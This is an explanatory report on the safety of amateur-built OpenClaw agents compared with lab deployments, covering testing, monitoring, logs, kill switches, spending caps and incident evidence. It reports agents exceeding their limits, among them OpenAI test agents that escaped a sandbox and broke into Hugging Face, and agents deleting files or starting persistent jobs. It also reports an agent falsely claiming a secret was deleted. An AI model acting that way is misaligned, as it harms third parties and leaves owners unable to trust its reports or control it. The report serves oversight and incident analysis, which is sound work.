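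Even owners who install updates and keep the default settings face some risk. OpenClaw 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and still stored credentials unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

In October, a user, Parvez Mohammed, tested OpenClaw version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with the sandbox off. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder, according to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026). Mohammed used a small model on the same computer, so a leading commercial model might have refused more of the requests, but the harness would still have allowed the actions. OpenClaw's built-in security audit flagged the missing sandbox as critical, but this helps only owners who run the audit and act on the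 result.

Owners who update late may also have to repair earlier damage. Installing a new version does not cancel an API key stolen through the old one, so the owner has to cancel the key with the provider and get a new one. Deleting a malicious skill does not remove a password-stealing program that the owner installed by following the skill's instructions.

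## Testing, monitoring and stopping an agent

An agent may make mistakes even if its owner installs every update, so the harm also depends on how soon somebody notices and can intervene. The owner needs to be able to test the agent before use, see its actions as they happen, reconstruct them afterwards, and stop them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of how they do this with their own agents. Both companies have staff and software for it, while an amateur typically has a chat window, some log files and their spare time.

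### Testing before use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several ways to check whether a model behaves as intended. Fixed tests measure known risks, simulated deployments imitate ordinary use, and adversarial audits try to provoke bad behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company keeps models in sandboxes during research, then tests and closely monitors them while its own staff use them, and has further safeguards for outside customers.

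An amateur-built agent can go from the setup conversation to working in its owner's real accounts in an afternoon. Summer Yue was more careful and tested hers on a small inbox, but that test could not reveal a fault that, by her account, appeared only with compaction. A copy of her real inbox would have been a better test, though she would have needed to suspect that the inbox's size mattered.

One successful trial also proves little, because the same agent can behave differently from run to run. In Aikido's imitation of the gym case, the agent cancelled a stranger's booking in two conversations out of ten. If the true rate were 20% and the runs were independent, an owner would have a 20% chance of seeing the fault in one trial and a 67% chance of seeing it at least once in five. Reaching a 95% chance would take 14 trials.

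An owner can run such trials safely with a spare mailbox, made-up files and a payment service in test mode. But the agent changes afterwards as it edits its memory and instruction files, the owner adds skills, and the maintainers release new versions. After a month, the owner is running a somewhat different agent from the one tested on the first day. A lab's products change too, but the lab can rerun its tests before each release.

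### Why a safe model can become an unsafe agent

A model's provider cannot do all the testing for an amateur's agent, though amateurs might reasonably assume that it has. Neumann and Singh (2026) explain why in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. A model reaches its users through a chain of components that different parties control, such as system prompts, filters, databases and tools. Each component changes what the next one receives, and Neumann and Singh call the combined result a cascade.

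One example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service uses these to classify the employee as in crisis. The language model then writes a response to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about someone who had a stressful day. A test of the language model alone would miss this error, because the model responded sensibly to what it received. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the bad outcome but not which component caused it.

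The paper's argument is conceptual and isn't backed by measurements, but it applies well to an OpenClaw agent. A provider tests its model with its own prompts, tools and memories, and the agent's owner then replaces nearly all of them. The provider can't test the owner's combination because it doesn't know what's in it.

*ClawsBench* (2026), which tested models and harnesses together in simulated workplaces, gives some direct evidence that a model's errors can depend on its harness. GLM-5, a Chinese model, made 25 calls with the wrong syntax for a document tool when it ran in OpenClaw. In Claude Code, its listed error was 29 Slack calls that used the wrong type of web request. The harness doesn't always matter so much. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the same kind of mistake 40 times in OpenClaw and 28 times in Google's own harness.

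Model testing is still useful, and Neumann and Singh want tests of whole systems to complement it. Most agents run on a few model families, so a provider that fixes a flaw in one model removes it from many agents at once. But the provider can't establish whether a particular agent, with access to a particular person's inbox and passwords, is safe to leave running.

### Watching an agent work

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors agents that its staff use. Probes and a second model check what the agent does. Suspicious cases can go to an investigative agent, then to another automated investigation, and finally to people who can intervene. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. An amateur can't run the probes through an API.

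In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists several overlapping checks: automatic review of its staff's Claude Code use, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and the informal attention of employees. According to SavvyMonk, a newsletter that summarised an Anthropic report with a similar list, the automatic review covered at least 10% of prompts for most employees, and a supervisor model that checked code edits and commands flagged about 10,000 items a week.

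Outsiders cannot easily tell how well these systems work. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines monitoring that reviews transcripts after the agent has acted. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged simulated attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts passed later filters and reached a human reviewer. OpenAI had reported that its monitor caught everything its employees caught, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about such monitoring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed publishing figures on how well people oversee its agents, and the company plans to let outside evaluators verify them.

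Amateurs mostly monitor their agents through chat messages and approval prompts, but Anthropic found that people stop paying close attention to such prompts over time, and built an automatic reviewer partly for that reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often users approved dangerous ones. OpenClaw owners who keep the default settings don't get approval prompts.

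*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined 342 reports of concrete security concerns from OpenClaw users, drawn from more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and from OpenClaw's security-tagged GitHub issues. The reports contained 521 weaknesses, only 18 of which concerned monitoring. This count may understate the problem, because a missing log causes no trouble until somebody needs it. Of the suggestions made by other Reddit users, 14% were about monitoring, auditing or defences that operate while the agent runs.

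### When the agent reports a success that did not happen

In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues recorded, an owner who monitored the agent in the easiest way, by asking what it had done, would have been misled. The day after Ash wiped its email setup and wrongly reported a secret deleted, its owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published an account titled "Nuclear options work". An owner who relied on that account would have believed the secret was gone, but Ash's owner had checked the mailbox himself and knew that it wasn't.

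The model bases such a report on the text it has received. Ash had received a command result confirming that the local reset had worked, but apparently nothing about the mailbox on Proton's server. That missing information caused both the failed action and the incorrect report, so asking the same agent again may produce the same answer.

A second question sometimes reveals an agent's mistake. When a researcher asked Jarvis for every email from a 12-hour period, it listed six. When he asked it to cross-check, it returned 18 and explained the discrepancy. But he had to suspect that the first list was incomplete, and nothing in it showed that 12 emails were missing.

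Owners need to check that an agent's output is correct and complete, not just that it exists. *WildClawBench* (2026) examined the failures among 300 OpenClaw runs with five models. Most of the failed runs left a wrong or partial result, and comparatively few left nothing. An owner who asked for a spreadsheet and found one in the right folder would still need to open it and compare it with the source.

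An agent's report can be accurate but come too late to prevent damage. In a "ClawsBench" task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite deleted all eight documents in a workspace, including three it should have kept, then identified the mistake partway through its reply.

It is better to check the results without using the agent. An owner can log in to the mailbox, look at the bank statement or open the calendar on a phone. For routine jobs, a small script can count the messages before and after each run and send the owner both numbers. The agent must not be able to edit the script, because the owner would then be relying on the agent again.

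### What the provider can see

The provider receives a lot of text from an amateur build, but it sees the owner's computer only through that text.

| Event | What reaches the provider |
|---|---|
| The owner gives an instruction | The message and whichever instruction files the harness includes |
| The model requests an action | The full request, since the provider's model produced it |
| The harness carries out the action | Only the result that the harness sends back |
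| A program keeps running in the background | The command that started it, but not what it does later |
| The owner has a purpose in mind | Only what somebody has written in the prompt |
| A tool returns false or incomplete information | The false version |
| Another company's model handles some turns | Only what remains in the history or notes that the harness sends |

The gym case shows how little API requests can reveal about intent. Aikido's researchers cancelled an imaginary person's booking on an imitation service, while Bird's agent, by his account, cancelled a real booking. The requests could look almost identical to the provider. Blocking all such requests would also block security researchers, but assuming they were tests would let real harm through.

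Anthropic ran into this problem in its study of how people use agents, "Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice", which gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) dates to 18 February. According to jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI, many of the highest-risk groups of activity were evaluations or simulated attacks rather than real use. About 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

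The study also found that Anthropic could not reliably link API requests into agent sessions. It could see complete sessions only in its own product, Claude Code. A single API request can show a lot because it may contain a long conversation, but harm that develops slowly, over many sessions and wake-ups, may look like a series of unrelated requests.

Owners who switch providers split the record further. The anonymous owner of MJ Rathbun used models from several companies, so no one company had a full record of what the agent did. A provider that takes over mid-conversation gets the earlier turns if the harness sends them, but not those the harness has replaced with a summary or kept in another session.

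Model providers receive the text an agent sends, but they may not check it. SavvyMonk wrote that the automatic monitors in Anthropic's report did not cover external deployments. This probably refers to monitors that look for misbehavior by models used by Anthropic's staff, not to the company's checks for misuse by customers. OpenAI said in its November account that its safeguards for outside use address both misuse and misalignment. Neither company has shown how often it notices an amateur's agent making an honest mistake.

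### Reconstructing what an agent did

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four occasions when its models had reached the open internet during security tests. One happened in January and Anthropic did not discover it until August, but the lab had kept records that it could search. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, sets out a formal process for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

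OpenClaw saves a record of each run, so one Reddit user's warning, quoted by Akhond and colleagues, is too strong as a general description of it: "No audit logging-If something goes wrong, you won't know what happened." But an amateur's records are usually on the same machine as the agent. An agent that can run any command may be able to change or delete them, and so can malware or an intruder. An owner who wants dependable evidence has to send a copy somewhere the agent can't change or delete it.

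Logs also have to contain the right details. Akhond and colleagues describe an OpenClaw issue in which weak auditing made prompt injection harder to detect and analyse, and the maintainers fixed it by recording more. To find out why an agent sent an email, an owner needs a record of the text the model received before the call, as well as a record of the call itself.

Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced activity traces on 14 October for its managed agents, main API and software kits. The traces use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does, step by step. They should help a small developer who collects and stores them, but they can't show what a command did on the owner's computer unless the harness records that too.

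An owner also cannot rely on the provider's logs, because providers keep API traffic only for limited periods, which vary with the customer's agreement and have legal exceptions. In 2025, OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect API abuse for up to 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. Short retention protects owners' privacy, since these logs can contain private email and medical details. But an owner who discovers in August what an agent did in January will probably find that the provider has deleted the logs.

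### Stopping an agent

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that after Anthropic's models reached the internet, the company added a system that, when triggered, blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. If the system only blocked the call, the agent could try another, and if it ended the task without an alert, there might be nobody to repair the damage.

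Yue had to run to her computer to stop her agent. An owner who is travelling can't do that, and may only be able to reach OpenClaw through a messaging app. A more reliable remote stop would shut down the gateway without involving the model, for example through the control panel of a rented server.

Shutting down the gateway may not stop programs that the agent has already started, because these can keep running without the model. Ash's two endless scripts were separate programs, and Flux, another agent in the same study, set up a scheduled job that would check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The owner has to find and stop such programs separately, and then cancel any password or key that the agent may have given away.

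The provider can stop answering an account's API calls, which ends its model's part in the work. But it can't kill a script on the owner's machine or recall a sent email. If the harness has a second provider configured, the agent may carry on with another model.

Without good monitoring, an owner trying not to stop an agent too late may stop it for no good reason. Shapira and colleagues began their experiments on loops after an owner saw two agents answering each other without end, panicked and took Flux down. In fact, every few messages a person had been prompting the agents to continue. A clearer view of who was writing would have prevented the shutdown.

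OpenClaw has an automatic guard against some loops, which can warn about a repeated action or block it. One part runs by default, but only just after the harness has compacted a conversation and retried. It stops the run if the last three results are byte-for-byte identical. If a failing website includes the current time in its error message, every result is different and this part never stops the run.

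Agents can get stuck repeating exactly the same failure. In "ClawsBench", GLM-5 on OpenClaw made the same failing call 137 times. The study's longest run, by Claude Opus 4.6 on Claude Code, lasted 179 steps, and steps 152 to 178 were all empty commands. A lab's own harness doesn't prevent loops either, but a simple limit on repeated calls would have cut both loops short.

### Runaway costs and spending caps

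A Reddit user in Akhond and colleagues' study reported that an OpenClaw agent "got stuck in a retry loop" overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours. Providers charge separately for input, the text sent to the model, and output, the text it produces. The cost is:

*C* = *T*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + *T*ₒ*p*ₒ

Here *T*ᵢ and *T*ₒ are the millions of input and output tokens, and *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ are the prices per million. Prices vary widely between models. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The user did not give the split, but agents generally read far more than they write. If 95% of the tokens were input, the loop would have cost 1.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $25, or $12. It would have cost $10 if all the tokens were input and $50 if all were output. Discounts for repeated text could reduce the bill.

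It takes surprisingly few calls to use 2 million tokens, because the harness sends the growing conversation again each time. If the first call has *s* tokens and each later call adds *a* more, the total input after *n* calls is:

*T* = *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

With *s* at 10,000 and *a* at 1,000, the total passes 2 million at the 55th call. Spread over six hours, 55 calls is one every six or seven minutes, which an owner might not notice even while using the same computer.

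A $12 loss is minor, but a loop that nobody stops would cost $1,440 in 30 days at the same rate of $2 an hour. A spending cap limits the loss to an amount the owner chooses in advance.

| Spending cap | When the loop stops | Cost over 30 unattended days |
|---|---|---|
| None | It doesn't | $1,440 |
| $20 a day | After 10 hours each day | $600 |
| $5 a day | After 2.5 hours each day | $150 |
| $50 a month | After 25 hours | $50 |

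The daily figures assume that the loop resumes whenever the cap resets. A $20 daily cap would not have interrupted the Reddit user's loop, which cost less than that. The best cap is therefore only a little above what the agent normally spends, and an alert at half the cap lets the owner check the agent before it stops.

Reported losses vary widely. Suzuki Shoten's *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong*, an owner's account, describes an agent that began working by itself at night and spent $1.29 in 2 hours and 36 minutes. The cause was an empty configuration file, which a person would read as "do nothing", but the model chose its own task. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) mentions a simple query that used millions of tokens and cost up to several hundred dollars because the model kept fetching a whole file to compare it. At Opus 4.6's prices,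 $300 would buy between 12 and 60 million tokens, so the model must have been more expensive or the token count very high. The paper argues that token limits deserve the same priority as limits on permissions.

At the top of the range, freeCodeCamp's *How to build a production safe agent loop* describes a Claude Code loop that cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. It also describes four agents that cost $47,000 over eleven days. Their developers had tested them successfully, and nobody noticed the loop until the invoice arrived. Both are anecdotes in a tutorial about preventing loops, and the wide range in the first suggests the figure is an estimate. If it is roughly right, the first loop was probably making many calls at once, since it spent at least 1,600 times as much per hour as the Reddit user's.

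Customers of lab-made tools have the same complaint. *Antigravity went into a loop and wasted all the tokens I bought*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes how the company's coding tool used up almost all the extra credit a user had bought. Another user replied that theirs had used up a week's allowance by repeating "Done" until they pressed the stop button.

A spending cap may cut off an agent halfway through moving files, and it stops useful work along with the loop. A cap with one provider doesn't limit spending with another, so a harness that switches models when one refuses a call could continue the loop on a second account. A cap also protects only the owner's money. An agent could delete hundreds of emails in ten calls of 20,000 tokens each, which would cost about $1 in input at Opus 4.6's price.

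### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Commercial agents in general are less well documented than the comparison with lab deployments can suggest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agent products, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It has 45 fields for each product, eight of them on safety. For 135 of the 240 safety fields, it found no public information.

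| Feature with public documentation | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Stable identification on the web | 7 |
| Sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 |
| Detailed traces of actions | 10 |
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

A system card is a developer's published account of a system's safety tests. The four products with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One passage in the paper counts only two, but the main findings name all four. Other developers mostly relied on tests of the underlying model, which leaves the gap that Neumann and Singh describe. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* notes that 13 of the products operated at the highest levels of autonomy and that, of those, only the four with system cards disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent.

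Four products that could run on their own had no documented way to stop them. One was n8n, a task-automation tool that hobbyists also use. For some business products, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

The Index covers prominent products, so it provides a baseline for comparison but does not measure amateur builds. Each product had to work with little setup and have either a large audience or a major company behind it. OpenClaw is not among the seven open-source products listed. The researchers recorded what companies had published and did not test the agents, so a missing entry may mean only that a company had a safeguard but did not disclose it. The entries stop at 31 December 2025, so they do not reflect the accounts of monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic published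 in 2026.

Even so, the Index gives some idea of what amateurs can learn from published examples. If large companies rarely publish how they test or contain their agents, amateurs have few examples to copy. An amateur's own agent usually has no public documentation, and often only its owner knows it exists.

### Identifying an agent on the web

Outsiders can help stop a faulty agent only if they can tell that it is an agent. Seven of the 30 products in the Index published a stable name that the agent gives to websites, along with the internet addresses it uses. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. For 21 products, the Index found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.

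ChatGPT Agent went furthest by attaching a digital signature to every web request, which the receiving site could check against a public key that OpenAI had published. A name is easy to copy, but a valid signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's agent. The signature can also help establish later what the agent did.

An amateur-built agent doesn't identify itself to websites unless its owner sets that up. If it uses the owner's browser at home, it has the owner's IP address and login, so its requests look like the owner's. The owner could sign the requests with a private key, but to a site that had never encountered the key, the signatures would show only that the same unknown party had sent them all. A gym that noticed strange cancellations from a member's account could block the account, but that would lock out the member as well as the agent.

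## What the incident reports show and what they cannot show

People use "AI incident" for anything from a risky setting to a stolen password. The evidence is easier to weigh with four separate terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm | An agent that can delete email when its job is only to suggest deletions |
| Vulnerability | A specific flaw that an attacker or an agent can exploit | OpenClaw's one-click flaw |
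| Near miss | An event that would have caused harm if something had not stopped it | Ash's refusal, in one channel, to obey a researcher who had copied its owner's name |
| Incident | An event that caused harm | The deletion of Summer Yue's emails |

Vulnerabilities and incidents do not always occur together. The US cybersecurity agency recorded no criminal use of the one-click flaw when it assessed the flaw in February, and Yue's incident involved no vulnerability, since her mail connection did only what she had permitted. The counts of exposed servers measure a hazard rather than actual harm. Near misses rarely become public, because an owner who stops an agent in time has lost nothing and has little reason to write about it.

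### How good the evidence is

The best evidence about a single event is a full log of what the agent did, along with a written investigation (a post-mortem) by people who have the log. Few amateur cases have either. The next best evidence is research on live systems. Shapira and colleagues, for example, recorded what their agents did, but they had also arranged the events.

An owner's account is weaker because the owner may have no log, misjudge the cause or leave out a mistake. Most information about the inbox and gym cases comes from such accounts. A press report can improve on the owner's account if the journalist questions the other people involved, but many reports only retell it. Automated incident trackers are the weakest source because they process press reports without checking them.

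This order has exceptions. A company that writes its own post-mortem has a reason to present itself well, and a journalist who has the logs may know more than the owner does.

### How one event becomes many entries

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI. It labels the events they describe as incidents or hazards, or files the articles as "complementary information". AI writes each summary and the reason for each label, and a notice warns readers not to report them as the OECD's official views.

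The monitor labels the gym case an incident. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* bases this on the agent getting its owner more access to classes than the gym allowed, which it says could deny other members a fair chance and so harm a community. The explanation doesn't mention the cancelled reservation, although that was the clearest harm to anyone and is in the entry's title. It also calls the harm indirect in one sentence and a direct result of the agent's use in the next. The label would be the same if the gym had confirmed the story.

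The OECD also labels its entry on the 1,800 exposed OpenClaw installations an incident. In the summary, it treats all of them as having leaked data, though an exposed server is only a hazard until someone gets in. The monitor has a separate entry for tens of thousands of exposed installations, which probably include many of the same machines.

At least a dozen outlets, agencies and databases have covered the gym case, and nearly all rely on Andrew Bird's account. ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026), for example, is a machine-written summary of a magazine article that discussed the case. It appeared in September, so a chart of mentions by date would show activity five months after the event. The AI Incident Database avoids some of this duplication by grouping reports of the same event under one number.

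Trackers can also put an event in the wrong category. ClawBeat's *AI Model Rules Are Not Security Controls* (2026) appears in a news feed about OpenClaw, but it summarises a breach by agents that OpenAI was testing in its own research environment. Anyone using the feed to count OpenClaw incidents would have to read each entry to exclude it.

### The York University study

Akhond and colleagues, of York University in Canada, studied what OpenClaw's users and developers had written, starting with more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums and 358 security-tagged issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page. There were too many posts to read by hand, so they used 20 sample posts to develop a screening prompt and ran it on two open-weight models. Human reviewers then read the 1,218 posts that both models flagged and kept 162, along with 180 of the GitHub issues.

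The researchers wrote the prompt to flag too many posts rather than too few. In one test sample, reviewers judged only eight of the 100 flagged posts relevant. Reviewers removed the false alarms, which took time but kept them from affecting the results. Missed posts were a bigger concern, so the team also checked 200 random posts that both models had rejected and found nothing relevant.

Although the sample of 200 contained no relevant posts, up to about 1.5% of the posts the filter removed could still have been relevant. The filter removed nearly 24,000 posts, so it could have missed up to about 350 relevant ones, more than twice as many as the team found. Akhond and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds.

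Two people independently reviewed each report, and a third settled their disagreements. They labelled the weaknesses using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software flaw that MITRE maintains. The two reviewers agreed exactly on 95.1% of the Reddit posts and 97.2% of the GitHub issues. Because reviewers can agree by luck, the study also gives a measure called Cohen's kappa:

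*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was high for both sources, at 0.875 for the Reddit posts and 0.905 for the GitHub issues. The Reddit value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 60% of the posts. However, the published figures cover only the reports that the team kept, not the thousand or so flagged posts that it discarded. Agreement between reviewers about what a post says also doesn't show that the post is accurate.

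The 342 reports produced 521 labels, which the team sorted into eight groups.

| Group | Labels | Share | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Weak logins, or agents that exceed their permissions |
| Exposure of data | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files that the wrong people can see |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that changes what the agent does |
| Unsafe execution | 61 | 11.7% | Untrusted skills and other software |
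| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services that outsiders can reach |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Loops that run up costs |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs or alerts |

Reddit users' advice had a similar emphasis. Of the 543 suggestions the team extracted from the comments, 27% concerned least privilege and 17% concerned isolating the agent. Akhond and colleagues take the repeated advice as a sign that users are making up for weak built-in safeguards, which is plausible given OpenClaw's default permissions.

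The table shows each kind of harm's share of the labels, not how likely that harm is. The study counted labels from both incidents and hazards. One Reddit user complained that OpenClaw "started to send messages in my Discord and Instagram" without permission, which is an incident. Another warned that a malicious email could steal data, which is a hazard. A single post that mentioned more than 900 exposed gateways received five labels, so a label may refer to one person's agent or to hundreds of servers. Counting labels also gives extra weight to posts that list many worries. Reddit posts averaged two labels each, and GitHub issues barely more than one.

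People also notice and report some harms more readily than others. Suppose 100 owners have agents that send unwanted messages, and 500 have agents that leak a stored password. If half the owners with unwanted messages post about them on Reddit, but only 2% of those with leaked passwords notice and post, there will be 50 reports of unwanted messages and 10 of leaks. Unwanted messages would make up 83% of the reports but 17% of the events.

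Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that public posts may over-represent visible failures and leave out silent ones. They also did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses. Their table is more useful to an owner as a checklist than as a ranking of dangers.

### The missing denominator

To find out whether amateur builds are riskier than lab deployments, a researcher would need a rate for each:

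*R* = *H*/*E*

*H* is the number of harms, and *E* is the amount of use during which they could have happened, measured in agents, hours or actions. The researcher would have to define harm the same way for both groups and count each event once.

A comparison of amateur and lab agents can depend on whether harms are counted per agent, per hour or per action. Suppose there are 100,000 agents of each kind, and each group causes ten harms in a month. The rates per agent are equal. But if each amateur agent runs for 300 hours and each lab agent for 30, the amateur agents' rate per hour is a tenth of the lab agents'. If the amateur agents are idle for most of that time and both groups take the same number of actions, the rates per action are equal.

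The two groups would also need to do similar work. An agent that edits code in a folder with backups has less opportunity to hurt anyone than one that answers its owner's email, so a lower rate for coding agents might reflect the job rather than the lab's care. The groups would also need to detect a similar share of the harms their agents cause. If labs noticed 80% and amateurs noticed 20%, the labs would look four times as dangerous even if the true rates were equal.

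No published count gives *R* for either group. For amateur builds, nobody knows *E*, because GitHub stars and internet scans don't show how many agents are running, and *H* includes only what owners notice and choose to report. Labs know much more about how customers use their own products, but they haven't published harms and usage in a form that allows this comparison.

Outsiders may not know how many incidents a lab has recorded. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI then refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. Even if the figure is right, outsiders would need the number of test runs to calculate a rate.

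Anthropic has come closer, since its transcript search found four escapes, or about one in 120 million transcripts. But this rate covers only one kind of event, and it doesn't show how many of the transcripts involved an agent that could have escaped. In early August, Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put the count at three, so the number may also depend on how much of its search a company has completed.

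### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach is a good test of the assumption that agents are safer when a lab runs them.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had closed the flaws and contacted law enforcement, but it didn't know which model the attacker had used.

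Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. They had been taking a test based on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped from their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

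OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a fuller timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another in a shared software store |
| About 26 May | Some agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised store offline |
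| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

In its July statement, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. The August report added that staff had seen warning signs since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. It also reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had hacked real systems during tests.

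The two companies' main figures are consistent. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline saying that Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. That period is longer than the one OpenAI gives for the break-in because it includes the time the agents spent reaching Hugging Face through other companies' systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) puts the whole campaign at roughly four and a half days, which matches Hugging Face's timestamps.

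OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content Hugging Face found they had accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test. The number of agents is less certain. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, while ClawBeat's summary puts the number at about 1,200, of which 700 took part in the breach. The same event can be counted as one incident, 41 compromised servers or 17,600 actions.

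The breach shows that a lab's staff and sandboxes do not reliably contain its agents. It doesn't show that lab products are more dangerous than amateur builds, because it happened during a research test rather than a deployment, and a model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, played a smaller part and ran without the safeguards that customers' versions had.

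OpenAI afterwards tested what some of those safeguards would have done. In preliminary experiments, the standard prompt and harness of Codex, its coding agent, could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test by more than 99%. Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. These results are OpenAI's own, but they suggest that the software around a model makes a large difference.

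Amateurs who don't use Codex lack its prompt and reviewer, though OpenAI applies filters against dangerous hacking requests to its standard customer deployments. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions when their proper tools didn't work. If a released model still has a tendency like that, an amateur's agent built on it will have it too.

### Detection, investigation, disclosure and compensation

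Labs still have advantages over amateurs once something has gone wrong. OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms in June and early July, which most amateurs' monitoring would not have done, but staff did not recognise their significance. The alert that led to the discovery came six days after the breach ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI says it has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, and that the expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, OpenAI's better equipment did not protect Hugging Face, which caught the intruder with its own monitoring.

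Incidents are also easier to investigate when a lab is involved. The two companies confirmed the connection by comparing stolen credentials and server names. If the agent had belonged to an amateur, Hugging Face might never have found its owner. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike and let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, work on its premises for six days.

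According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need more access, with investigators able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. An amateur could give investigators their own transcripts, but only the provider could give them access to the model's training data.

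Providers' safeguards can make an investigation harder for the victim. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. An amateur investigating what malware did to their agent could have the same problem and may not have a computer that can run a large model.

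OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it found the connection, but it did not describe the earlier warning signs until August. Authorities can also find OpenAI easily. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, after a group of states had demanded answers, and California sued in November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports. In the matplotlib case, by contrast, the agent's owner came forward by choice and stayed anonymous.

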